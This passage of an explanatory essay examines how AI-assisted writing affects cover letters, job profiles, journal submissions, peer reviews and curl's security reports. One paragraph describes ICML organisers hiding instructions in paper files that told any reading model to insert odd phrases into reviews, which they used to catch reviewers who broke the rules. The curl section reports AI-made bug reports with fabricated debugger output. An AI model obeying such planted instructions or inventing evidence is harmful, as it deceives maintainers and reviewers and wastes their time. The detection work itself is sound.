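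This may be why Cui and colleagues found no change in interviews, hires, completed jobs, bids or wages in the five months after the launch, whereas wages fell by 5 per cent in the simulation. Simulated employers could also see reputations, but in that model reputation and the other visible facts explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Ability there means only what a freelancer could show by writing, and a separate term covers anything else that a good record reveals. In the same data, a reputation one standard deviation higher went with a roughly 8 percentage point higher chance of a five-star finish, against about 5 points for tailoring. Employers who turned to work histories were therefore relying on something that had been at least as informative as the letter.

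Newcomers have no work history to show employers, so a good letter had been one of the few ways for them to stand out. In the simulation, newcomers are hired about 7 per cent less often once signals disappear, and freelancers with high reputations are hired 2 per cent more often. More than four in five freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's post-ChatGPT sample applied as newcomers at some point. Reputation scores also have weaknesses. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites earlier research showing that a freelancer's first few reviews have an outsized effect on later work, and that ratings are less useful to employers when nearly everyone has a high one.

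The effect may be worse in other labour markets. A graduate looking for a first job, or a school leaver applying to university, has no list of rated projects to show. A letter for a permanent job may take an evening to write rather than a minute and a half, so it may have carried more information before AI. Freelancer.com also limits free members to six applications a month, and those on the cheapest plan with the AI writing button to a hundred. Employers without such limits may get many more applications.

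Both studies cover tools from 2023 and early 2024, and neither has data after July 2024. The market has changed since then. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes a fall in demand for freelance work since ChatGPT, sharpest in coding, writing and image generation. It also cites evidence that top-rated freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI fared no better than others, and perhaps worse. A strong record may help a freelancer compete with other applicants, but it does not help if the employer no longer posts the job.

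Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could rely more on short trial hires, and Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models when a similar approach would work. Applicants in the model can send a letter, with or without AI help, and also do a supervised work trial, where AI cannot do the work for them. The trial alone separates able applicants from weak ones if it is long enough that weak applicants would have to put in more effort than a good assessment is worth to them. If it is shorter, able applicants also need an impressive letter, and they may have to make that letter more elaborate as AI improves because weak applicants can imitate it more easily.

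In some cases in the model, a longer trial makes it more profitable for the AI company to sell to weaker applicants, and the employer ends up knowing less. The model is not based on data, and for a $100 coding job, a supervised trial might take longer than the job itself.

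## An experiment on job applications and startup pitches written with ChatGPT

The Freelancer.com studies had no direct record of each freelancer's ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided this problem by recruiting writers whose work experience they already knew, then asking employers and investors to guess that experience from the texts. They also worked out when AI should make such guesses more accurate.

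### Whose text improves more

In their model, the quality of a text is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, any boost from AI, and luck. The evaluator wants to know the writer's expertise but sees only the total. Everyone has the same reason to make an effort, so the evaluator can allow for it. The boost from AI is harder to allow for because it differs from person to person.

Suppose half of all applicants are experts. An expert's letter scores 1 point and a non-expert's scores 0, but half the letters in each group gain an extra point by luck. A score of 2 must come from an expert and a score of 0 from a non-expert. A score of 1 is equally likely to come from either, so the evaluator puts the chance of an expert at 50 per cent. The squared error is the square of the difference between the stated chance and the truth (1 for an expert, 0 for a non-expert). It is 0.25 for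 a letter that scores 1 and zero for the others. Half the letters score 1, so the average is 0.125.

| What AI adds | Experts score | Non-experts score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.125 |
| One point to everyone | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0.125 |
| One point to a random half of each group | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.167 |
| One point to non-experts only | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.25 |
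| One point to experts only | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Three points to non-experts only | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 0 |

If AI improves only the non-experts' letters by a point, evaluators learn nothing from the letters. If it improves only the experts' letters, evaluators can tell from every letter whether its writer is an expert. A boost that varies at random but favours neither group also raises the error, because it acts like extra luck. In the last row, non-experts' letters are so good that evaluators can recognise them by their quality, though Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice.

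When all these quantities follow bell curves, the general result is

average squared error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the text. AI helps the evaluator if it strengthens that correlation. If expertise, luck and the boost all vary equally, the correlation between expertise and the boost has to exceed about 0.37 before evaluators do better than they did without AI.

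A demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram suggests that AI sometimes favours experts. Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them. Both improved with the tool, but the artist, who knew which techniques to ask for, made far better use of it. In a podcast episode also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that AI is likely to favour non-experts when a test has a low ceiling, because experts already score close to it and only non-experts have room to improve.

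### Four texts from each writer

In the spring and summer of 2023, Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 writers and 801 evaluators on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, at about $12 an hour. About half the writers applied for jobs in data science or management consulting. The others pitched business ideas in education or retail to investors. Each writer had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote for both. The researchers told people from education, for example, to make their "actual experience sound as similar to retail as possible". The writers wrote both texts unaided and then used ChatGPT to improve them, so each produced four texts.

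The evaluators had experience of hiring or investing in the field, and each read eight texts. They knew which texts had been written with help from ChatGPT, and that some writers were exaggerating. For each text, they estimated the chance that the writer had really worked in the field, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent. They also rated the text from 1 to 5, and said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a background check on the applicant or market research on the business idea. This produced 6,438 judgements, about half of them on texts by experts.

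In this experiment, an "expert" was anyone with previous experience in the field. Fradkin doubted that a real expert in data science would write cover letters for $12 an hour. Cowgill replied that the theory only requires some people to know more than others, which is true. But if the two groups differed only slightly in knowledge, evaluators would have struggled to tell them apart with or without ChatGPT. Participants also always wrote the unaided version first, so the measured effect of ChatGPT includes any gain from a second attempt.

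### What rose by 4 to 9 per cent

Evaluators were poor at spotting experts even without ChatGPT. According to the published counts, they gave real experts an average 47 per cent chance of being experts, and non-experts 42 per cent. With ChatGPT, the averages were 47 and 44. If a judgement counts as right when it falls on the correct side of the middle band, and half right when it falls in that band, accuracy went from 54 per cent to 52, when guessing would give 50. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

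Cowgill and colleagues summarise the loss as a 4 to 9 per cent fall in screening accuracy, but neither of the measures behind that range counts right and wrong answers. The 4 per cent is a rise in evaluators' uncertainty, calculated as p(1 − p), where p is the stated chance, so it is highest when p is 50 per cent. In the model, evaluators are exactly as confident as the evidence justifies, so more uncertainty means more error. The real evaluators were too confident, so some extra uncertainty was not necessarily a bad thing. Their average squared error without ChatGPT was 0.30, whereas answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25.

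The 8 to 9 per cent is the average proportional rise in squared error. The plain average hardly moved, from 0.304 to 0.307. The two results differ because the proportional measure is very sensitive to changes in good judgements. Going from 10 points off the truth to 30 multiplies the squared error by nine, whereas going from 70 points off to 90 raises it by only two thirds. With ChatGPT, the share of judgements that were both right and nearly certain fell from 22 to 19 per cent. Judgements that were nearly certain and wrong also became slightly rarer, which offset the loss in the plain average. Even on the proportional measure, the estimate with full statistical controls is compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 17 per cent.

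ChatGPT therefore made evaluators more hesitant, and probably a little worse at a task they already did with little accuracy. The headline figure does not mean that an employer would make 4 to 9 per cent more bad hires.

The evidence that the texts became more alike is much stronger. ChatGPT raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 and the reading level from the end of high school to the end of college. The variance of the readability scores fell by more than half. Weak texts improved a lot and strong ones only slightly. The evaluators gave the ChatGPT texts higher marks but did not think more of the writers were experts, and their estimate stayed at about 45 per cent.

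They also said they would pay about $2 more per text for further checks, above an average of $37, but these payments were hypothetical. In a follow-up survey, people with hiring experience most often wanted an interview instead, which takes an employer far longer than reading a letter.

### Writers from non-English-speaking countries

The overall result combines two opposite effects. On the proportional scale, ChatGPT raised evaluators' squared error by nearly a fifth for writers in Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowered it by about a sixth for writers in countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. Evaluators' uncertainty did not differ clearly between the two groups of countries.

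In the model, this difference comes from who gained more from ChatGPT. The researchers' estimates imply that it improved non-experts' ratings by about 0.14 points more than experts' in English-speaking countries, while elsewhere it improved experts' ratings by about 0.22 points more than non-experts'.

Cowgill and colleagues expected this. A Polish entrepreneur who has spent a career in education may struggle with general English but know the English names of the software that schools use. She can tell ChatGPT what to include and notice when a draft is wrong. Somebody with neither the language nor the experience is less able to do either. Experts in these countries did change their texts more than non-experts when they got access to ChatGPT.

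Research on newer models supports part of this explanation. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 models. The models did not repeat spelling mistakes, but their answers mirrored the vocabulary and rhetoric of the requests, and the least fluent requests got noticeably worse answers. People who know the right terms should therefore get better drafts, although the study varied only fluency, not expertise.

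ChatGPT raised the ratings of writers outside the English-speaking countries by only about 2 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for writers in those countries. If it had simply removed a language barrier, the writers outside should have gained the most. Experts among them gained more than the 2 per cent average, so non-experts must have gained almost nothing. A tool that needs less guidance than the ChatGPT of 2023 might help those non-experts too, and evaluators would then lose their advantage.

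### Corrected profiles and hiring

Writing help raised hiring in a much larger experiment. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who signed up to a large online labour market in June and July 2021. New members write a profile that serves as their résumé. For a random half of them, a program underlined errors and awkward phrases and suggested corrections. Unlike ChatGPT, it could not write new paragraphs or take instructions.

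The researchers analysed the 194,700 people whose profiles had some text and passed the site's checks. The group with help made 5 per cent fewer errors per word, and weak writers improved most. Employers hired 3.34 per cent of the group with help within a month, compared with 3.09 per cent of the others. This is the reported 8 per cent increase, and it amounts to one more person hired for every 400 who had the tool. The true increase could be from 3 to 13 per cent.

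Among newcomers who found hourly work, those with the tool earned 10 per cent more, $19.01 an hour instead of $17.25. They had not sent more applications or asked for higher pay, so employers apparently chose more expensive workers.

Wiles and colleagues found no sign that the tool led employers to hire people who then disappointed them, as it should have if good writing had been evidence of ability. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.56 out of 10 for workers given the tool and 8.63 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain, and employers rehired both groups equally often. Wiles and colleagues therefore favour what they call the clarity view, in which good writing is not itself evidence of ability but helps the reader see the ability that the facts in the résumé reveal.

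To illustrate their model with numbers, suppose 50 of 100 newcomers do work worth $20 an hour and the other 50 do work worth $10. Employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. At first, 20 of the able workers write a clear profile and earn $20. Employers cannot tell the remaining 80 apart, so they pay them the average, $13.75. If a writing tool helps another 15 able workers write clearly, those 15 also earn $20, and the average for the remaining 65 drops to $12.31. Employers pay some workers more, but pay still matches the average value of the work. The less able workers earn less because fewer able people are left in their group.

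This works only because the model assumes that less able workers cannot write a profile that makes them look able, however hard they try. That is plausible when workers use a program that corrects grammar, but much less plausible when they use ChatGPT, which can give a retail novice something convincing to say about retail.

The evidence that employers were satisfied is also weaker than it looks. The extra hires were only about 7 per cent of those hired from the group with the tool, so even poor work by them would barely change the group's average rating. If the tool added hires without replacing any others, the published averages imply that the extra workers scored about 7.6, a point below everyone else, with a wide margin of error. Wiles and colleagues calculate that the extra workers are unlikely to have been more than 2.4 points worse, so they could still have been moderately worse. Cowgill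 likewise told Benzell and Fradkin that the results do not rule out worse hires. On the other hand, these employers were paying more, and people who pay more are usually harder to please.

### Hidden ability or missing ability

Whether help with writing improves hiring depends on why the unaided writing was poor. If applicants had the ability but could not express it, like Fourie's researcher, who has good data but writes English slowly, help lets employers see that ability. If applicants wrote poorly because they did not know the subject or had not read the job post, help hides that from employers.

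The kind of help matters too. A grammar check doesn't change an applicant's claims. It probably removes little of what employers on Freelancer.com rely on, since they had cared much less about good general writing than about tailoring. The button on that site, however, supplied the tailoring itself. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT changed some writers' topics as well as their wording.

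Recruiters may also ignore the parts that AI improves. In two field experiments on cover letters, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not bring those applicants more interviews, because the models mainly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants had used AI, they put more value on good letters written by people.

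Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44 per cent less time writing and were 19 per cent more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires. The posts were more generic, and the extra ones came from employers who were less serious about hiring. The effort of writing a post had been discouraging such employers, and without it jobseekers wasted time on applications that led nowhere.

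It is more natural to assume that poor prose hides ability when people are writing in a second language, but the hiring evidence for this is mixed. More than 80 per cent of the newcomers in the profile experiment came from countries where English is not the native language, and the tool removed more errors from their profiles than from other people's. It raised their chance of getting hired by 8.4 per cent, compared with 7.35 per cent for workers from English-speaking countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wiles and colleagues accept that prose may be a real sign of ability in jobs that involve writing, but they had too few hires among people who write for a living to tell whether the tool led employers to choose worse writers.

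## Submissions and reviews at the journal Organization Science

Organization Science, a leading management journal, used its own records to study how AI-assisted writing has affected its editorial work. In April 2026 its AI Task Force, four editors including the editor-in-chief, Lamar Pierce, published the results in *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews that the journal received between January 2021 and February 2026.

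The researchers ran the texts through Pangram, the detector that Oxide uses on its blog posts, which scores each text from 0 to 100 per cent. They took a score below 15 per cent to mean little or no AI writing, and one above 70 per cent to mean that a model wrote most of the text. For submissions, they scored only the abstracts. When they checked 230 full papers, they found that the abstracts were a fair guide to the average paper but unreliable for any single one.

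Submissions rose by 42 per cent. The task force calls this the increase since ChatGPT, although its earlier comparison period runs to November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Monthly submissions rose by a similar proportion, from about 88 before the release to 121 afterwards. The number of abstracts with little or no AI writing fell, and by February 2026 most submissions contained some AI writing.

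The task force concludes that AI accounts for nearly all of the growth in submissions. The counts alone can't prove this, because many authors now use a model to write papers they would have submitted anyway. These papers are counted in the AI group instead of the human group, but they don't add to the total.

### What the Flesch formula counts

The task force also reports that writing quality has declined, mainly on the evidence of a score called Flesch Reading Ease. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* gives the formula:

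score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and dense academic prose can score below zero. The sentence "Small teams learn faster when they talk often" has 8 words and 10 syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 8.12 − 105.75, or about 93. "Frequent communication accelerates organizational learning in smaller teams" has 8 words and 23 syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 8.12 − 243.225, or about −45. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, and a management scholar would understand either at once.

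The formula uses only the numbers of words, sentences and syllables. "Small teams learn faster when they never talk" also scores 93, and so does the original sentence with its words in reverse order. The score therefore does not measure whether a claim is true, new or sensibly argued.

The average abstract from January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on readability than the average from January 2021. If the scores follow a bell curve, it was harder to read by this measure than roughly nine in ten abstracts from five years earlier. Texts with high AI scores also did worse on three other readability scales, but those scales depend on sentence length and long words too, so they add little independent evidence. The AI-heavy abstracts had more jargon and more nouns made from verbs, but they also had fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specific details such as numbers.

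It is less clear whether this harms readers. Miletić and Falk's specialists found machine-polished passages clearer despite their longer words, and the predicted reading speed for rewritten news articles was only slightly lower. Thiel (2026, *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*) objects that the Flesch score measures Anglo-American taste, and that a scholar trained in German philosophy could write brilliantly and score badly. Two of the tastes she lists, active voice and linear argument, don't affect the score, but she is right that it can't measure the quality of ideas.

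### Which papers the editors turned away

Editors do judge ideas, so their decisions are better evidence. An editor at Organization Science can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection). A paper that survives review usually gets an invitation to revise and resubmit. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
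|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15 to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30 to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last figure will probably rise a little. Of the 144 mostly-AI papers that went to reviewers, 46 had no recorded rejection or invitation to revise, presumably because many were recent. Among papers with a decision after review, editors invited revisions for 15 per cent of the mostly-AI ones and 23 per cent of those with little or no AI.

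Harder prose explains only a small part of the gap in desk rejections. Abstracts that were one standard deviation easier to read had a desk-rejection rate 2 to 3 percentage points lower. Mostly-AI abstracts were about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than human ones, which accounts for three or four points of the 26-point gap. The rest could be because the research was weaker, or because editors recognised AI prose and thought less of it. The task force considers it unlikely that editors spotted AI use in this period but did not test this, and some of those editors see more than 250 manuscripts a year.

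Papers scoring between 15 and 30 per cent for AI writing did as well as papers with almost none. Task force members used AI to write code, outline the discussion and improve phrasing for their own article, then revised the text extensively by hand. The article scored 8.8 per cent. This fits the view that the sender's review matters more than the first draft, but the score reflects only the wording and would miss careful review that left a model's sentences in place.

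### Who does the extra work

The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, all of them volunteers. The load on each senior editor therefore stayed level or fell, and the extra work shows up mostly in the larger headcount. Nobody recorded how many hours the editors spent.

Papers with AI scores above 30 per cent made up a quarter of submissions after ChatGPT's release and a third of desk rejections. Reviewers saw much less of the problem, since fewer than 6 per cent of the papers sent to them were mostly AI-written. Editors at other journals probably see the rejected papers later. Of 412 mostly AI-written papers that Organization Science rejected, about 1.9 per cent had since appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8 per cent of rejected papers with little or no AI text. None of the 412 had appeared in a selective journal.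 The comparison is uncertain because 1.9 per cent is only eight papers.

Worse reviews harm the authors who receive them. More than 30 per cent of recent reviews at the journal show some AI use. The task force compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits, to separate the effect of AI from differences between papers and reviewers. Reviews written entirely by AI scored 2.4 standard deviations lower on reading ease than human ones and were about as long. They also discussed theory more and data less.

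The task force measured reviewers' attention to theory and data by counting words such as "framework" for theory and "sample" for data. In mostly-AI reviews, data words made up about 6 percentage points less of the total than in human reviews, and theory words about 6 points more. The shift is modest, and word counts don't measure whether a reviewer found the flaw in a dataset. The direction is still worrying because an author can revise an argument after publication more easily than collect new data.

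AI reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Thiel takes this as mild support for an official AI reviewer trained by the journal, since even uncontrolled AI reviewing does not seem to distort decisions. The task force suspects that editors ignore these reviews and rely on the other reports and their own judgement. If so, the paper's outcome is unharmed, but its author loses a useful report and its editor has more to work out alone. The Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III* describes these losses and adds that desk rejections take editors' time away from developing better papers.

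Labelling AI reviews would at least save editors from guessing which reviews are AI-generated. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the AI conference AAAI gave every 2026 main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review.

### Whether AI made the papers worse

Sorting papers by AI use depends on the detector, but the totals for submissions and reading ease do not. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested a slightly later version of the detector, Pangram, on abstracts from the journal PNAS. It flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. However, it missed between 6.5 and 79.8 per cent of abstracts rewritten by 23 language models, depending on the model, and 26.5 per cent of the rewritten abstracts in the social sciences. A high score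 is therefore strong evidence of AI use, but the low-scoring group at Organization Science probably includes some AI text.

Those missed texts may be the plainer ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's scores tend to rise with long words and academic vocabulary, which also lower a Flesch score. Part of the link between AI scores and hard prose may therefore come from the detector rather than the models. But that comparison pooled human originals with AI rewrites, so the scores could equally have risen because models favour such words.

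Pangram gives the label "AI-generated" to about 3 per cent of reviews that a person wrote and a model only polished, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). That error rate barely affects averages over thousands of texts, and the task force reports only such averages. It matters more when organisers act on individual scores. The AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to reject 178 position papers, 18.4 per cent of those submitted, though it also used author declarations and other safeguards.

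A larger problem is that authors choose whether to use AI. Those with weak results or little time may be the most likely to let a model write the paper, and editors might have rejected their work anyway. The task force examined this by comparing papers with the same first author. Across different authors, going from no AI to all AI was associated with a 25-percentage-point rise in the chance of a desk rejection. Among papers with the same first author, the rise was 5.5 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 17-point rise. Reading ease still fell by about one standard deviation when the same person used AI heavily.

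Thiel concludes that the effect on rejection is entirely due to who uses AI. The range is too wide for so strong a conclusion, but she is right that the result deserved more prominence than the one sentence and endnote the task force gave it. In the endnote, the task force argues that the journal receives too many AI-heavy papers either way. This is a fair point about workload, since AI may let people who write weak papers submit more of them without making any one paper weaker.

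The task force tested whether the extra papers came from schools under more pressure to publish. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including Organization Science. After it launched the list in 2005, some schools published much more in those journals and others hardly changed. The task force matched 48 schools that had responded strongly with 48 that had published about as much beforehand but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded strongly increased their submissions by 0.10 a month more than the others, and the whole difference came from abstracts with AI scores above 15 per cent.

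That is one more paper from each school every ten months, or about 58 a year from all 48. The journal's annual total grew by several hundred, so this difference explains only a small part of the growth. More than half of the extra papers scored between 15 and 30 per cent, and editors treated papers in that range as favourably as human-written ones. Only about eight a year were mostly written by AI. Career incentives therefore seem to lead people to write more with AI, but the comparison gives little evidence that they are responsible for the worst papers. When the task force left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the overall difference shrank by a third and could have been due to chance.

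In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, Pierce blames universities that count publications and says they should judge scholars on their best few contributions instead. The task force also raises the idea of submission fees that increase with the number of papers an author has under review, which follows the same logic as e-mail postage.

### Authors writing in a second language

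Authors who work in a second language have the most to gain from a tool that writes fluent English. The task force could not see anyone's native language, so it looked at teams whose members all worked at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries. These teams adopted AI writing faster than other teams. Editors rejected their papers without review 32 percentage points more often than papers from other teams with similar AI scores, and using AI did not narrow the gap.

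Results were a little better at the review stage. For teams with a member at an institution in an English-speaking country, going from no AI to all AI was associated with an 11-point higher chance of rejection after review. For other teams, the chance of rejection was almost the same.

The task force's data can't distinguish between several explanations for these results. Editors may have rejected papers mainly for their topics or methods, not their English. Thiel thinks that when reviewers complain about the writing, the problem is often an unfamiliar way of building an argument, which a model doesn't change when it smooths the sentences. Authors with good ideas but weak English may also have used AI lightly, so that their papers scored below 30 per cent. The data do, however, show no sign that Pangram mistakes second-language English for machine text, since papers from before ChatGPT got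 nearly the same scores wherever their authors worked.

Across the sciences, AI has helped authors produce more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) from January 2018 to June 2024. After authors first posted a paper with signs of AI writing, their output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent on the biology site bioRxiv and 60 per cent on the social science site SSRN, compared with similar authors whose papers showed no such signs. The gains ranged from 43 to 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and from 24 to 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

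These figures probably overstate the effect. An author counts as an AI user from the month the detector first flags one of their papers, which is more likely to happen when they are posting a lot anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. But taken with the results from Organization Science, the difference between the groups suggests that AI has made writing in English less work without yet making a given paper more likely to get past an editor, at least in management research.

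### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also used the Flesch formula, but they reversed its sign and called the result writing complexity, which they treat as a traditional mark of good science. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without detected AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

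Organization Science's editors, by contrast, slightly favoured abstracts that were easier to read. Whether a low Flesch score is a good or bad sign in human writing therefore seems to depend on the field, and the task force should not have treated the score simply as "writing quality". The task force and Kusumegi and colleagues did both find that heavy AI use together with complex prose predicts a poor reception.

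The signal reversed here, whereas Spence's theory predicts that a signal stops being informative once it becomes equally easy for everyone. One possible explanation is that models write complex prose by default and careful authors simplify it, so complexity in an AI-assisted paper suggests that nobody revised the draft. Another is that authors with weaker results rely more on the model. Either way, complexity would be a sign of missing work, and readers could use it until authors learned to ask their models for plainer sentences. The study's detector learned from the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and worked only on abstracts, so the study cannot show whether the pattern holds for current models.

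### A randomised experiment with reviewers

The strongest evidence that AI does little harm in peer review comes from ICML, another large machine learning conference. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Kim, Deng and colleagues worked with the organisers of ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers. Reviewers under a strict policy could not use language models. Those under a permissive policy could use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

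Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers chose 1,686 at random for strict reviewing and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. They accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under the strict policy and 26.5 per cent of those under the permissive one. The average scores, on a scale of 1 to 6, were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 7 per cent longer, and the senior reviewers who supervise the process rated them very slightly higher. Scores were also almost identical in a separate comparison of reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a policy and who had reviewed the same 940 papers.

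However, the experiment compares two policies, and many reviewers broke the one they were under. In a later survey, 22.5 per cent of those under the strict policy admitted using a model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it banned. The organisers had hidden instructions in the files of papers under the strict policy that told any model reading them to insert two odd phrases into the review. This exposed 398 reviewers who had submitted their own papers to the conference, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers.

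The result's implications for AI use depend on how much the rules changed reviewers' behaviour. Pangram classed 48 per cent of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned strict rules as human-written, against 35 per cent from those assigned permissive rules, a difference of 13 percentage points. If that difference accounts for the policy's whole effect, AI use could have moved a reviewer's score by up to half a point in either direction without the experiment detecting it. The survey found a 69-point gap in self-reported use, which would reduce that limit to about a tenth of a point. The true gap is probably between the two, because people under-report breaking rules and Pangram can't detect AI use that only helped someone read the paper.

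Reviews seem to become less discerning when reviewers leave the judgement entirely to a model. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers than human reviews. When the researchers had a model write entire reviews, its ratings were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. People who used a model while reviewing largely avoided this problem. That fits the ICML result, since the permissive policy allowed help with reading and polishing but left the verdict to the reviewer.

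Even the small rise in perceived quality at ICML may come from length. Half of the difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues controlled for review length. They also cite a 2022 NeurIPS experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

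## Security reports to the curl project, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the editors of Organization Science, people who receive reports of software bugs can often test the claims by running the code, so they can count how many fluent reports were true. One of the longest such records comes from curl, a free program that moves data across the internet. Its code runs in phones, cars, games consoles and kitchen appliances. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads its development, puts the number of installations at about 30 billion. Most of the figures on the project's security reports are his own counts.

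### What one report involves

Most reports have reached the project through HackerOne, a website that collects them from outside researchers. As Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), somebody on the seven-person security team usually replied within an hour. To find out whether the claim was true, the team then analysed it, questioned the reporter and ran any reproducer (a small program that triggers the fault). This took from hours to several days, and most reports did not get past this stage.

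If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on whether its severity was low, medium, high or critical. The team then wrote a fix, worked out which versions had the flaw and which change had introduced it, and published an advisory explaining the flaw. The flaw also got a CVE number, which the software industry uses to track known vulnerabilities.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that checking one report takes three or four people perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes up to three hours each, for a total of 1.5 to 12 working hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, so a single worthless report can use up all their curl time for the week.

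### Reports of bugs that did not exist

The project received 86 reports in 2024 and 140 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 28 November 2025. Almost 13 per cent of the 2024 reports described real vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 6 per cent in 2025. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he reports a steeper fall, from above 15 per cent in earlier years to below 5 per cent. The decline began in the second half of 2024, which may be why the 2024 rate was lower than in earlier years.

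By the newsletter's figures, the team confirmed about 11 vulnerabilities in 2024 and about 8 in 2025, while unconfirmed reports rose from 75 to 132. Of these, the obvious machine-made nonsense that Stenberg calls AI slop rose from 6 reports to 28. Even without the slop, the confirmed share of reports halved, from about 14 to 7 per cent. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better, because he could think of no other reason why researchers had suddenly got so much worse.

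One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. It included the test set-up and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it failed. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that he "wasted far too much time" on it. Debugger output used to be good evidence because the easiest way to get it was to make the program crash. Once a model could invent it in seconds, the team had to check the evidence as well as the claim.

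### Declarations, bans and a fee

The project first asked reporters to declare on the submission form whether they had used AI. According to Brockmeier's account of a conference talk that Stenberg gave in early 2026, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used it. Cheap-talk theory predicts this when a truthful answer can only hurt the person who gives it. Public shaming helped a little, but bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers the reputation of users who send bad reports, but newcomers have no reputation to lose.

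Many people suggested charging for each report, which would have made reporting a costly signal again. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile in a project that tries to be open to everyone. It would also put off some people with genuine findings and create work, such as taking money from many countries and handling refunds and complaints. He has not ruled it out.

A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 to submit a report and paying $20 if it proves real. Reporters would then expect to gain only if they thought their claim was more likely true than false. That would discourage people who doubt their claims, but Stenberg thinks many who sent worthless reports sincerely believed they were helping, so some of them would probably pay.

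The curl project stopped paying for security reports on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, with rewards ranging from $500 to $10,000 depending on severity. The project also moved security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code.

### More reports, and better ones

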